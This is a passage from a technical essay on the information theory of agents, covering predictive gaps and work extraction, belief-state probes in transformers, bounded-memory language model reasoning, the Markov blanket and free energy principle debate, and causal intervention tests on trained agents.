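*Information Thermodynamics of Agents* measures what a memory has lost for the purpose of prediction. The *predictive gap* is the information that past readings and actions hold about the next reading, beyond what the memory already provides:

$$I(A_{0:t}, S_{0:t-1}; S_t \mid M_t)$$

The actions include the one just taken, because the agent in that paper acts before each reading. If the gap averages zero over a long run, the agent is *maximally predictive*.

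For the lamp with the button left alone, the actions never vary and drop out. When the third reading arrives, the memory holds only the second, so the gap is

$$I(S_0; S_2 \mid S_1) = H(S_2 \mid S_1) - H(S_2 \mid S_0, S_1)$$

Two neighbouring readings agree with probability 0.644, which leaves 0.939 bits of uncertainty about the third reading for someone who knows the second. If the first two readings agreed, the third matches them with probability 0.701, which leaves 0.880 bits. If they disagreed, the third matches the second with probability 0.540, which leaves 0.995 bits. The average uncertainty for someone who knows both is

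$$0.644 \times 0.880 + 0.356 \times 0.995 = 0.921$$

The gap is therefore 0.939 − 0.921, or about 0.018 bits. The first two readings together give about 0.079 bits of information on the third, and a memory of only the second keeps roughly three quarters of that. For the fourth reading, the gap grows to 0.026 bits, because the memory has lost two readings.

### When forgetting pays

A small gap seems desirable, and an agent that only watches also has a physical reason to close it. A physical system in a known state can do work as it becomes random, as a compressed gas does when it expands. Each bit of randomness gained yields at most $k_B T \ln 2$ of work, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. This is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. An agent that predicts its input well receives that input in a nearly known state and can extract work from it.

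*Information Thermodynamics of Agents* applies this principle to the whole loop. In each round, the agent turns a reading and a memory into an action and a new memory. The work it extracts is at most the resulting increase in entropy. Over a long run, the entropy of the memory itself cancels, because each round's new memory is the next round's old one. In units of $k_B T \ln 2$, the most work the agent can extract per round is the long-run average of

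$$H(A_t \mid M_t) - H(S_t \mid M_t)$$

The agent gains from actions that its own memory can't predict and from readings that its memory can.

This bound rests on several idealisations:

- The same physical system carries the reading before the agent's step and the action after it.
- All the system's states have equal energy, and it stays in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature.
- The agent's control apparatus returns to its starting condition after every step.
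- The agent's design already includes the exact statistics of the loop.

Earlier work by Boyd and colleagues covered agents that process a ready-made tape of symbols, so their outputs never affect later inputs. In that setting, the two terms don't interfere, so the agent can choose its outputs at random and forget them, while remembering everything about its inputs that helps it predict. Any predictive gap is then lost work. At the third reading of the untouched lamp, for example, an agent that remembers only the last reading loses 0.018 units of work. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* proves that for tapes, the most efficient agents of any given memory size are exactly those that satisfy both principles.

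Feedback can break this rule. The paper's proof uses an environment with two actions. Action 0 always produces the reading 0, and action 1 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A maximally predictive agent must remember which action it has just taken, because the action affects the next reading. But a remembered action adds no randomness, so the first term is zero and the agent can't extract any work.

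| Agent | Unpredictability of action | Unpredictability of reading | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| always takes action 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| takes action 0 with probability 0.71, remembers it | 0 | 0.293 | −0.293 |
| takes each action with probability 0.5, forgets it | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| takes action 0 with probability 0.71, forgets it | 0.872 | 0.601 | 0.272 |

The last agent is the best possible. It forgets its actions, but it doesn't make them as random as it could, because action 1 makes the readings harder to predict.

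A second example connects the two settings. A reading of 1 is always followed by 0, and after a 0, the agent's action influences the next reading to a degree $r$ between 0 and 1. At $r = 0$, where the action has no influence, predictive agents reach the maximum of 1/3 unit per round, compared with 0.08 for memoryless agents. With partial influence, the best agents found by numerical search predicted better than memoryless agents but worse than maximally predictive ones. At $r = 1$, where the environment responds deterministically, maximally predictive agents were again among the best.

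The theorem shows that some environments require an agent to balance prediction against forgetting, but the second example shows that this tradeoff can disappear at the extremes, so it is not a law for all feedback loops. The result also applies only to extracting work. An agent that earns points for a lit lamp has no reason to forget its actions unless storing them uses scarce resources. The paper describes the possible relevance to computers and organisms as speculative.

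### Belief states inside trained networks

Training doesn't specify what a neural network should remember, so researchers have looked inside trained networks to find out. Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models, which learn to predict the next token in a sequence. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a list of numbers called the *residual stream*.

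Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. Belief states for such a process are points in a triangle, and for this one they form a fractal. They then fitted a *linear probe* to estimate the correct belief state from weighted sums of the 64 numbers in the network's final residual stream. The estimated points reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe was not imposing the shape on arbitrary data.

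In another process, several of the 36 belief states predict the same next token but different later ones. A network trained only on the next token retained information about the more distant future, although it might have merged these states. Distances between its internal states matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The retained information was visible only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

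Exact beliefs take a lot of memory when the world has many parts. A belief about five lamps requires 31 numbers, one for each combination of states except the last, which follows from the others. If the lamps are independent given the readings, five numbers are enough, one for each lamp. But suppose a sensor reports only whether two lamps match. Its reading is a collider, so conditioning on it can make the lamps dependent. After the report "match", each lamp may still be on with probability 0.5, and two separate beliefs would then leave out the fact that the lamps match.

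Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks learn one joint belief about several hidden processes or a separate belief about each. They combined five processes into a single stream of tokens, with nothing to mark the separate parts. A joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity fell to about 10. A joint belief would need 135 to reach the same threshold. When the researchers made the processes dependent even given the tokens, networks still learned separate beliefs first, although this made them less accurate, and added dimensions only gradually.

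These experiments used artificial sequences, whereas *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used ordinary text that a language model wrote while a hidden variable with eight states subtly altered its word choices. The variable kept its state with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to a neighbouring state on a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer then learned from about 100 million tokens of this text. A probe of its activations identified the hidden state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was produced. The fit to the ideal observer's beliefs was moderate ($R^2 = 0.49$).

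A network can reach much of this score without having learned how the state changes. A control network, trained on text whose hidden state jumped to any other state at random, reached $R^2 = 0.41$ on the same documents. The two networks performed alike before each document's first change of state, which supports Jerpelea's view that the remaining difference comes from having learned the ring. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports only preliminary findings and leaves open whether language models hold such beliefs about the natural hidden variables of text, such as the topic or the type of discourse.

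### What a linear probe does and does not show

A successful probe shows that the belief can be worked out from the network's activations, but not that the network uses that information. This is again the difference between seeing and setting. To test whether the network uses the information, we can change the activations and observe the output.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with the three-state network from 2024. They fitted an ordinary probe, moved the activations along the probe's directions, and checked whether the predictions changed to match the new belief. The predictions hardly changed. A second probe, fitted with a penalty on large weights, recovered the beliefs about 40 times less accurately, but its errors under intervention were about 100 times smaller.

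The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each independent direction of variation, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda / n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations barely vary can get an enormous weight, even if its covariance with the belief is tiny. One direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. The network's output didn't depend on it.

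The 2024 finding holds in a stronger form, because the penalised probe found directions through which beliefs control the output. But the penalty doesn't guarantee finding such directions. Emneby and colleagues chose its strength by testing the interventions, and too strong a penalty made the results worse again.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found the same separation in language models that had never been trained on the task. They asked 12 models to predict the next symbol in sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. As the sequences grew longer, the predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer. To test whether a model used a belief, they copied activations from its run on one sequence into its run on another. In Qwen-3-1.7B, this moved the predictions as expected at later layers. For a process that required tracking beliefs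 over long stretches, it did not do so at the earliest layers, although a probe could already read the belief there. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the belief well, but copying activations did not move the predictions as expected at any layer.

An estimate based on a short window of recent symbols, rather than the exact belief, best controlled Qwen's predictions. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the ideal observer in this way, even where a longer memory would improve predictions. As with the lamp's readings, a window works well when recent symbols agree and less well when they conflict, which is also when remembering more would help an agent most. The evidence covers only small artificial alphabets, and a linear probe can miss beliefs that a network stores in a more complicated form.

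### Language models with a bounded memory

A language model that reasons at length normally conditions each new token on all the text before it. Its state is the whole text, so the Markov property holds trivially, but the state keeps growing. The computation needed to compare every token with every earlier one grows with the square of the text's length.

Some systems instead delete the earlier text at intervals and carry forward only a limited passage $Z$. Given the question $Q$ and this passage, whatever the model writes next is independent of the deleted text:

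$$P(\text{later text} \mid q, z, \text{deleted text}) = P(\text{later text} \mid q, z)$$

The software enforces this independence, so it holds even if the passage omits something important. In practice, the model may or may not learn to include what it needs.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues tested this in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), using mathematics problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model wrote up to 8,000 tokens, then the software erased everything except the question, the first hundred or so tokens and the last 4,000. The model then wrote up to 4,000 more tokens, and the erasing and writing repeated up to a total of 24,000. The researchers trained the model by rewarding correct answers and compared it with the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens with nothing erased.

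The model with bounded memory matched or slightly exceeded the full-context model on three mathematics competitions and on tests of science and programming. A full-context model limited to 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5 percentage points lower, so the extra reasoning was useful even though the bounded-memory model could no longer access most of it. Beyond the 24,000 tokens of reasoning used in training, the bounded-memory model kept improving up to 128,000, while the full-context model stopped improving.

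How much computation this saves depends on the length of the reasoning. For reasoning that averages 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months instead of 27 on one H100 processor. When the reasoning is shorter than about 32,000 tokens, erasing text can require more computation, because the model has to process each retained passage again.

The size of the passage matters too. Accuracy was slightly lower with chunks of 4,000 tokens and a carried passage half as long, and clearly lower with chunks of 2,000. Much larger models could also work this way without special training. GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 problems on a graduate-level science test with its memory bounded and 159 with full context. Crosswords were harder because the solver has to keep track of the grid and all the words found so far, which may not fit in the passage.

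Agents that search the web or shop online face the same problem, since each step brings in new text. *MEM1* (2025) trains a model to rewrite a compact internal state at every step and discard the rest. On a task with 16 linked questions, the 7-billion-parameter version performed 3.5 times as well as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger general-purpose model, while using 3.7 times less memory. This doesn't isolate the effect of bounded memory, because the two models also differ in size and training. *The Markovian Thinker* makes a cleaner comparison, using the same starting model and reward in both conditions.

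An agent's memory can extend beyond its limited context. *PRO-LONG* (2026) uses coding agents' ability to manage a memory through programs. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments, it raised scores by an average of 18 percentage points over the same coding agents without it. If an agent can look up old records, they form a second path from past to future, so the text in its context no longer screens off the past. The agent's memory $M_t$ then has to include the stored records as well.

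## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

The modeller has to divide the agent from the environment before drawing the loop diagram. In the lamp example, the modeller assigns the memory to the agent and the lamp to the environment, then draws the arrows, which imply the independences. Some researchers hope to infer the boundary from the probabilities instead, by looking for variables that screen off one part of a system from the rest.

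### Markov blankets

Judea Pearl introduced the term *Markov blanket* for a set of variables that, once known, makes a variable or group of variables independent of everything else in the model. In a Bayesian network, a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents always form such a set. The other parents are needed because each child they share with the variable is a collider, so knowing the child can make its parents dependent.

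The memory $M_1$ has the parents $S_0$ and $M_0$ and the children $A_1$ and $M_2$, and both children have $S_1$ as their other parent. These five variables are the Markov blanket of $M_1$, and they span three time slices. For the whole series of memories $M_0, M_1, M_2, \ldots$, the blanket is the whole series of readings and actions, and the series of lamp states has the same blanket.

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, made Markov blankets central to the *free energy principle*. According to *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025), the principle explains why anything that physically exists looks as if it infers the properties of its environment. *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) describes the blanket as a statistical boundary between a thing and what it is not. The blanket consists of sensory and active states, which separate the thing's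 internal states from external ones. In the notation of the loop, the condition is

$$P(e_t, m_t \mid s_t, a_t) = P(e_t \mid s_t, a_t)\,P(m_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The probabilities are those of a steady state, in which they no longer change. All four variables belong to the same moment, so this condition is much stricter than independence given the whole series of readings and actions.

### From a blanket to an agent

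The argument from a Markov blanket to something like an agent has five premises. The first three follow *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (2020), and the last two follow *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021).

1. A thing that exists separately from its surroundings has some degree of independence from them.
2. This independence takes the form of a Markov blanket.
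3. Internal states don't directly influence the sensory states in the blanket, and external states don't directly influence the active ones.
4. For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. The average internal state can therefore represent a belief about what is outside.
5. Internal and active states tend to change in the way they would if the thing were updating this belief and acting on it.

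A thing can be partly independent of its surroundings without having a blanket, because there may be no set of present variables that screens it off exactly. The blanket equation also doesn't imply the pattern of influences in premise 3. It treats $E$ and $M$ alike, so we can't use it to tell which way influence runs round the loop, as Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal blankets*.

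Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion covers many things that nobody would call agents. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) treats the wall, rim and handle of a cup as its Markov blanket. Friston and his co-authors use the example of a mercury thermometer, where the air temperature is the external state, the mercury's temperature is the sensory state, its volume is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Given the volume, the air temperature adds no information about the height, because the volume determines the height, as it would in any measuring tube.

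Active inference means perceiving and acting as if to support a belief about the world. In *The Markov blankets of life*, proponents distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference and attribute autonomy only to systems with the adaptive kind. That distinction must come from something other than the presence of a blanket.

### A memory that the present reading doesn't screen off

The lamp is a counterexample to the claim that a loop of sensing and acting implies a blanket at a single moment. Suppose nobody presses the button. At time 1, an observer knows the current reading $S_1$ and that the action is "leave". The memory $M_1$ holds the reading from time 0.

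| Present reading | Lamp is on, if memory is "on" | Lamp is on, if memory is "off" |
|---|---|---|
| "on" | 0.919 | 0.584 |
| "off" | 0.416 | 0.081 |

The reading and the action don't form a blanket, since a blanket would make the two figures in each row equal. The figures differ because the memory and the lamp's present state both depend on the lamp's earlier state, $E_0$. The path $M_1 \leftarrow S_0 \leftarrow E_0 \to E_1$ contains neither the present reading nor the present action, so knowing these doesn't block it.

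The example also meets the steady-state requirement. An untouched lamp that starts on or off with equal probability stays at those odds, so the table is the same at every later time. The lamp agent that presses its button also has no blanket. In the long run, given the reading "on" and the action "leave", its lamp is on with probability 0.96 if the memory holds "on" and 0.86 if it holds "off".

Rosas and colleagues give a general reason why memory causes trouble, which they credit to Nathaniel Virgo. If the present reading and action screened off memory from environment, the memory could hold no more information about the environment than about the reading and action:

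$$I(M_t; E_t) \le I(M_t; S_t, A_t)$$

For the untouched lamp, the left side is 0.17 bits and the right side is 0.06. An agent violates this limit whenever it remembers enough about something it is not currently sensing or acting on, which is one of the main uses of memory.

The lamp would have a Markov blanket in some special cases: if its sensor never made mistakes, if the lamp took a fresh random state at every step, or if the agent remembered nothing. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue that there is rarely a reason to assume that internal and external states are independent given only the present sensory and active states, and often a reason to assume that they are not. Under mild assumptions, however, they are independent given the *history* of the sensory and active states. For the untouched lamp, that history includes the reading $S_0$, which blocks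 the path between memory and lamp.

### Causal blankets

Rosas and colleagues replace the blanket at a single moment with one defined by prediction. They divide a system into two processes, $X$ and $Y$, and ask what the past of each adds to the other's next step. Write $x_{\le t}$ for the history of $X$ up to time $t$. Two histories of $X$ belong to the same class if they make no difference to the next step of $Y$:

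$$P(y_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, y_{\le t}) = P(y_{t+1} \mid x'_{\le t}, y_{\le t})$$

Two histories of $X$ belong to the same class if, for every history of $Y$, they give the same probability to each possible next value of $Y$. The active variable $\hat{A}_t$ is the class of $X$'s history. The sensory variable $\hat{S}_t$ is the class of $Y$'s history, grouped in the same way by its effect on the next step of $X$. The pair $(\hat{S}_t, \hat{A}_t)$ is called the *causal blanket*.

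A causal blanket always exists and is unique, apart from the names of the classes. As with predictive states, any other summary that predicts equally well can only divide the classes further. The construction works without a steady state and for processes that aren't Markov chains.

Suppose the button is left alone, and let $X$ be the memory and $Y$ the lamp and its sensor. The next memory copies the current reading, so the sensory variable is that reading. The memory has no effect on the lamp, so the active variable is constant. The memory may still be informative about the lamp at the same moment, which the causal blanket allows.

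A further theorem recovers independence for whole series. It requires *factorisable dynamics*, meaning that the next steps of $X$ and $Y$ are independent of each other given both histories:

$$P(x_{t+1}, y_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, y_{\le t}) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, y_{\le t})\,P(y_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, y_{\le t})$$

The blanket can replace $Y$'s history in the first factor and $X$'s history in the second. Multiplying over all time steps then gives one product that contains only $X$ and the blanket, and another that contains only $Y$ and the blanket. The series of $X$ and $Y$ states are therefore independent given the series of blanket states.

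The working lamp agent fails this condition if the modeller divides the system into memory and lamp alone, because the same reading affects the next step of both. In the long run, the causal blanket fails to account for an average of 0.12 bits of dependence per step. Rosas and colleagues suggest using this leftover dependence to measure how badly a system fits the description of a perception-action loop. For the lamp, though, the misfit comes from the size of the time step. If the sensor, agent and lamp changed one after another in separate steps, the dynamics would be factorisable.

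Because of this generality, *every* division into two parts has a causal blanket. One can put the sensor on one side and the lamp and memory on the other, or divide a room down the middle. A low score for leftover dependence doesn't identify agents either, because two objects that never interact have no leftover dependence.

If some variables are hidden, a causal blanket captures what helps predict the next step, which may differ from what would change it. Suppose a hidden timer goes off at random, flashing a light and then, a second later, ringing a bell. The light's history helps predict the bell, so it appears in the active variable, but covering the light wouldn't stop the bell from ringing.

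### Extracting sensors and actions

In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) apply a similar grouping to present states instead of histories. They construct sensor and action variables from memory and environment as *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* does, with the same independence assumption. They prove that adding these variables leaves the joint distribution of all memory and environment states unchanged. This holds because environment states that share a sensor value give the same probabilities for the next memory state, and memory states that share an action value give the same probabilities for the next environment state.

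The extracted sensor need not match the physical one. In the untouched lamp example, the next memory is "on" with probability 0.8 if the lamp is on and 0.2 if it is off. Because the two lamp states affect the next memory differently, the extracted sensor has a separate value for each and never makes a mistake. The physical sensor's errors appear instead as randomness in how the memory responds. We can't tell from records of the memory and lamp which description is correct.

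The construction also requires someone to separate memory from environment in advance and assign each a fixed set of variables. This is a problem for things that move. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule, and a glider travels across it by occupying different cells at different times. Biehl and Polani therefore represent possible agents as *spatiotemporal patterns*, which are particular values of chosen cells over several time steps.

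Such a pattern acts at time $t$ if, with everything outside its cells the same, a different pattern could have occupied those cells and had a different next step. The pattern's next step then cannot be predicted from its surroundings at that moment. This definition would also count purely random events as actions, so Biehl and Polani rely on the choice of patterns, or on a later account of goals, to exclude them.

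*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* identifies another problem with methods that find boundaries separately at each moment. After two gliders collide, such a method may find a structure at the next time step without establishing which glider, if either, that structure continues. The thesis identifies the same problem in the Markov blanket that Friston used in 2013 to describe a living organism.

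### The dispute over the free energy principle

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) examined that 2013 argument and later versions in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They found two definitions of a blanket in the literature. Under the first, internal states don't directly affect external or sensory states, and external states don't directly affect internal or active ones. The second is the independence equation for a single moment. They used systems with linear influences and normally distributed noise to prove that neither definition implies the other.

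The untouched lamp already shows, in discrete time, that the influence condition can hold without the independence. For the opposite case, imagine an internal quantity $x$ and an external quantity $y$ that affect each other directly:

$$\dot{x} = -x + y + \text{noise}, \qquad \dot{y} = -y - x + \text{noise}$$

The dots denote rates of change, and the two noises are independent and equally strong. A high $y$ pushes $x$ up, while a high $x$ pushes $y$ down by the same amount. In the steady state these effects cancel, so $x$ and $y$ are independent at any one moment. An observer who tested only for independence would find a boundary between $x$ and $y, even though they constantly influence each other.

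The critique also challenges the step from blanket to inference. Let $q(e \mid m)$ be the belief about external states that the internal state $m$ is supposed to encode. The free energy is

$$F(s, a, m) = \log \frac{1}{P(s, a, m)} + D\big[q(e \mid m)\,\|\,P(e \mid s, a, m)\big]$$

The first term measures how improbable the state is. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, measures how far the belief is from the correct probabilities, and is zero only if they match. The 2013 argument inferred that they match because $D$ doesn't change as the internal and active states change, but a constant $D$ need not be zero. Biehl and colleagues gave examples that satisfy both blanket conditions and in which $D$ can be arbitrarily large. In other examples, there is no suitable belief that depends only on the internal state.

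Friston and colleagues agreed that the influence condition doesn't generally imply the independence. Their reply restricts the principle to systems that satisfy both, and adds conditions sufficient for this. The conditions rule out any *solenoidal* flow that couples the internal and active states to the sensory and external ones. Solenoidal flow is the part of a system's motion that circulates without changing the steady-state probabilities, as the mutual pushing of $x$ and $y$ does. Friston and colleagues attribute blankets that arise without sparse influences, as in the $x$ and $y$ example, to fine-tuning. The example does need fine-tuning, since $x$ and $y$ become dependent as soon as one pushes harder than the other.

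They also replied that a constant $D$ of any size leaves the system's motion the same, because only changes in free energy affect the motion. This defends using free energy to describe how a system moves, but it doesn't make the supposed beliefs accurate. In their version, beliefs belong to the *average* internal state given the blanket, so the system can be interpreted as performing inference only on average. Biehl and colleagues had already objected to this version because the average depends only on the blanket's state, and so can't contain any information about the outside that the blanket lacks.

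*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022) finds that the restricted principle applies only to extremely specialised systems, which combine a blanket with the required restrictions on solenoidal flow. These systems generally lack the asymmetry between sensing and acting expected of an agent. Correlations can spread past the sensory and active states over time, much as the lamp's past links it to the agent's memory.

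### Paths, and a test on chemical spots

Since then, some work on the free energy principle has moved from single moments to whole paths. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, state that a system in which internal and external variables interact only through a boundary does not generally have a blanket in its steady-state distribution. The internal and external variables are independent given the boundary's whole path, which acts like a known outside force on two separate systems. This agrees with Virgo, Rosas and Biehl's argument about sensorimotor history, so the two sides have come much closer on independence.

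Beck and Ramstead also write that a blanket indicates a possible division into two interacting subsystems "and nothing else". They present an algorithm that labels each small element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or outside it, and lets the labels change over time. In simple tests, it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse and a simulated cell. The algorithm allows a boundary to move or exchange material, but having such a boundary doesn't make an object an agent, since a fuse, like a cup, isn't one.

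Researchers still disagree about what a Markov blanket implies about inference. *Life, its origin, and its distribution* (2025) states the free energy principle in what it calls an "obviously tautological form": a system that stays distinguishable from its environment must behave in a way that keeps it distinguishable. A principle that is true by definition can't identify which systems have beliefs. Some critics start from what an agent can do. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment.

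Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested the single-moment condition on a simulation of two reacting chemicals, in which spots of one chemical grow, divide, compete for the other and die. Pearson measured the average concentration inside each spot and in a ring just outside it, then conditioned on the flow of both chemicals across the boundary. The dependence between inside and outside rose from 0.11 to 0.19 bits. The flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, so it is a collider. Conditioning instead on the concentrations at the boundary reduced the dependence by only about a fifth.

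A thicker boundary did work. Pearson conditioned on the flow and on a band of the surrounding chemicals, then measured how much the inside still depended on the region beyond the band. A typical spot had a radius of about 21 pixels, and the controls were disks of the same size in places without a spot.

| Width of band | Dependence for spots (bits) | Dependence for empty disks (bits) |
|---|---|---|
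| none | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 pixels | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 16 pixels | 0.05 | none detected |
| 24 pixels | none detected | none detected |

The test is limited because the simulation is deterministic, while Friston's theory assumes random fluctuations, and because Pearson summarised each region with a few averages. A full description of the boundary might screen off more than its average concentrations do, and so might conditioning on its past. But the disks show that a successful blanket needn't mark out anything special, since any patch of a medium in which influence spreads locally has one if the band is thick enough. In Pearson's data, the only result specific to the spots is that they need a band about 8 pixels wider than empty patches do.

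## Tracing information and testing agents by intervention

Researchers disagree about how to find an agent's boundary in data. They can instead choose a boundary, then use the unrolled network to trace information around the agent-environment loop and plan experiments on agents.

### Controllers evolved to remember where they started

Klyubin and colleagues used their 2004 network to study how an agent can gather information by moving. Their agent moves on an infinite grid with a source at the centre, whose signal has strength $1/d^2$ at distance $d$. A gradient sensor indicates which of the four neighbouring cells has the strongest signal, with ties broken at random. At each step the agent moves to one of those four cells. The environment variable $E_t$ is the agent's position, and the memory $M_t$ is the state of a small automaton that always starts in the same state.

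The researchers looked for controllers whose memory after five steps held as much information as possible about the starting position, measured by $I(E_0; M_5)$. The agent was equally likely to start in any cell of a 5 by 5 square around the source, so its starting position carried $\log_2 25 \approx 4.64$ bits of information. A four-state automaton can hold at most 2 bits. The search began with five random automata. In each of 1,000 generations, the researchers kept the five best and bred five mutated offspring from each.

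They evolved one population of controllers that always had to follow the gradient and another that could move freely. The unconstrained controllers clearly retained more information. A gradient follower's causal graph has no arrow from memory to action, so its memory can't influence where it goes or what it senses next. An unconstrained agent can use earlier readings to choose its next one, through the path $M_1 \to A_1 \to E_2 \to S_2$.

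Klyubin and colleagues also calculated the most information that a memory of a given size could retain from all of a gradient follower's readings. Their results suggest that this limit may hold for unconstrained controllers too. If so, free movement helped the agents get closer to the limit but not exceed it.

In a larger version, with an 11 by 11 starting area and 15 steps, some controllers divided their memory into separate features of the starting position, such as whether the agent had started in the northern or southern half, and whether it had started on a "black" or "white" cell, as on a chessboard. Nobody had specified these features. Selecting the controllers, however, required knowing the true starting position, which a robot working alone would not know. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) analysed such evolved representations in more detail in *Representations of Space and Time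 in the Maximization of Information Flow*.

### When shared information is also a flow

In this experiment, mutual information measures a causal effect, although it doesn't usually reveal causes. The researchers drew the starting position $E_0$ at random, independently of everything else, so $E_0$ has no parents. Any open path from $E_0$ to the final memory therefore follows the arrows forwards, and observing a starting position gives the same probabilities as setting it. Klyubin and colleagues called this "injecting" information into a variable.

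Without injection, two variables can share information even when none flows between them. For example, the agent's memory of the untouched lamp shares information with the lamp, but changing the memory by hand would not affect the lamp.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, therefore defined *information flow* by replacing observations with interventions. To measure the flow from $X$ to $Y$ while holding $Z$ at the value $z$, they compare the effect of each setting of $X$ with the average effect:

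$$I(X \to Y \mid do(z)) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid do(z)) \sum_{y} P(y \mid do(x, z)) \log_2 \frac{P(y \mid do(x, z))}{\sum_{x'} P(x' \mid do(z))\, P(y \mid do(x', z))}$$

They then average over the values of $Z$. If nothing is held fixed, $Z$ drops out. The table applies the measure to the lamp.

| Variables | Mutual information (bits) | Information flow (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| memory $M_1$ and lamp $E_1$, button untouched | 0.17 | 0 |
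| lamp $E_0$ and lamp $E_1$, agent at work | 0 | 0 |
| the same, with the action $A_0$ known (left) or set (right) | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The second row is zero in both columns because the agent's response cancels the lamp's tendency to stay as it was. Setting the action from outside removes that response and reveals the influence. The flow is then higher than the mutual information, because an observer who sees the agent's own action can already partly guess the lamp's first state and so learns less from observing that state.

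The graphical test for flow is simpler than d-separation because it considers only paths that follow the arrows, and these contain no colliders. When $Z is set from outside, $X$ is guaranteed to have no effect on $Y$, whatever the probability tables, if and only if every such path from $X$ to $Y$ passes through $Z$.

Ay and Polani also compare two pairs of units that look identical to an observer. In both pairs, one unit shows 0 while the other shows 1, and they swap values at every step. Each unit in the first pair copies its partner's last value, while each unit in the second inverts its own. Transfer entropy, a popular measure of the information one series adds to a prediction of another based on that other series' own past, is zero for both pairs. The information flow from one unit's present value to its partner's next value is 1 bit in the copying pair and 0 in the inverting pair.

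This measure requires experiments or knowledge of the mechanisms, and it describes a disturbed system. Ay and Polani compare it to putting dye in a river to trace the water, but point out that flows of information, unlike flows of water, don't add up. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) notes that the measure has no chain rule, so the flow from two variables together need not equal the flow from one plus the extra flow from the other. The paper proposes an alternative that has a chain rule and doesn't disturb the system.

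When two series form a loop, *Directed Information* (2026) splits their mutual information into a forward part and a feedback part. The feedback part equals the average difference, in bits, between observing one series and setting it. For example, the lamp agent's first action shares 1 bit with the first two readings. All of it is feedback, because the first reading fully determines the action, so an observer would be wrong to attribute any of it to the effect of pressing.

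### Testing trained agents

Déletang and colleagues applied the same distinction to agents trained by reinforcement learning, treating each agent as a black box. Their method has three steps:

1. Place the agent in a simulator that can rewind a run, change one thing and let it continue.
2. Draw a small causal graph of a hypothesis about the agent, such as "the floor determines which way it turns".
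3. Estimate the graph's probabilities from about 1,000 runs, including runs with interventions, and compare what happens when a variable merely has a value with what happens when someone sets it.

In one experiment, agents had to collect a pill at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor. One agent had trained in mazes where each floor type always went with the same pill location, and another had trained with every combination. In a second maze, a floor tile at the entrance showed which way to turn at the far end. Two agents, one with internal memory and one without, were tested there, and each could see only one tile in any direction. The table gives the probability of ending on the left when the pill was on the left.

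| Agent | Only observed | After an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| trained with floor and pill matched | 0.996 | 0.536 (pill placed regardless of floor) |
| trained with every combination | 0.996 | 0.996 (same) |
| with internal memory | 0.996 | 0.996 (pushed to the opposite wall) |
| without internal memory | 0.990 | 0.107 (same) |

The first agent was following the floor. The last one walked along the wall on the side where it would have to turn, so its position served as its memory. In the network, information about the entrance tile reached its final action through $E$ instead of $M$, and the push cut that route. Anyone who only watched would have concluded that all four agents had learned their tasks.

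In another experiment, an agent's competence hid a cause, as it did in Kennaway's control systems. A reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed, and a key opened it. The agent almost always fetched the key when the door was closed, and about half the time when it was open. It got the reward with probability 0.974 when it had taken the key and 0.989 when it hadn't, so the key looked useless. When the researchers decided whether the agent took the key, the probabilities were 0.979 with the key and 0.497 without.

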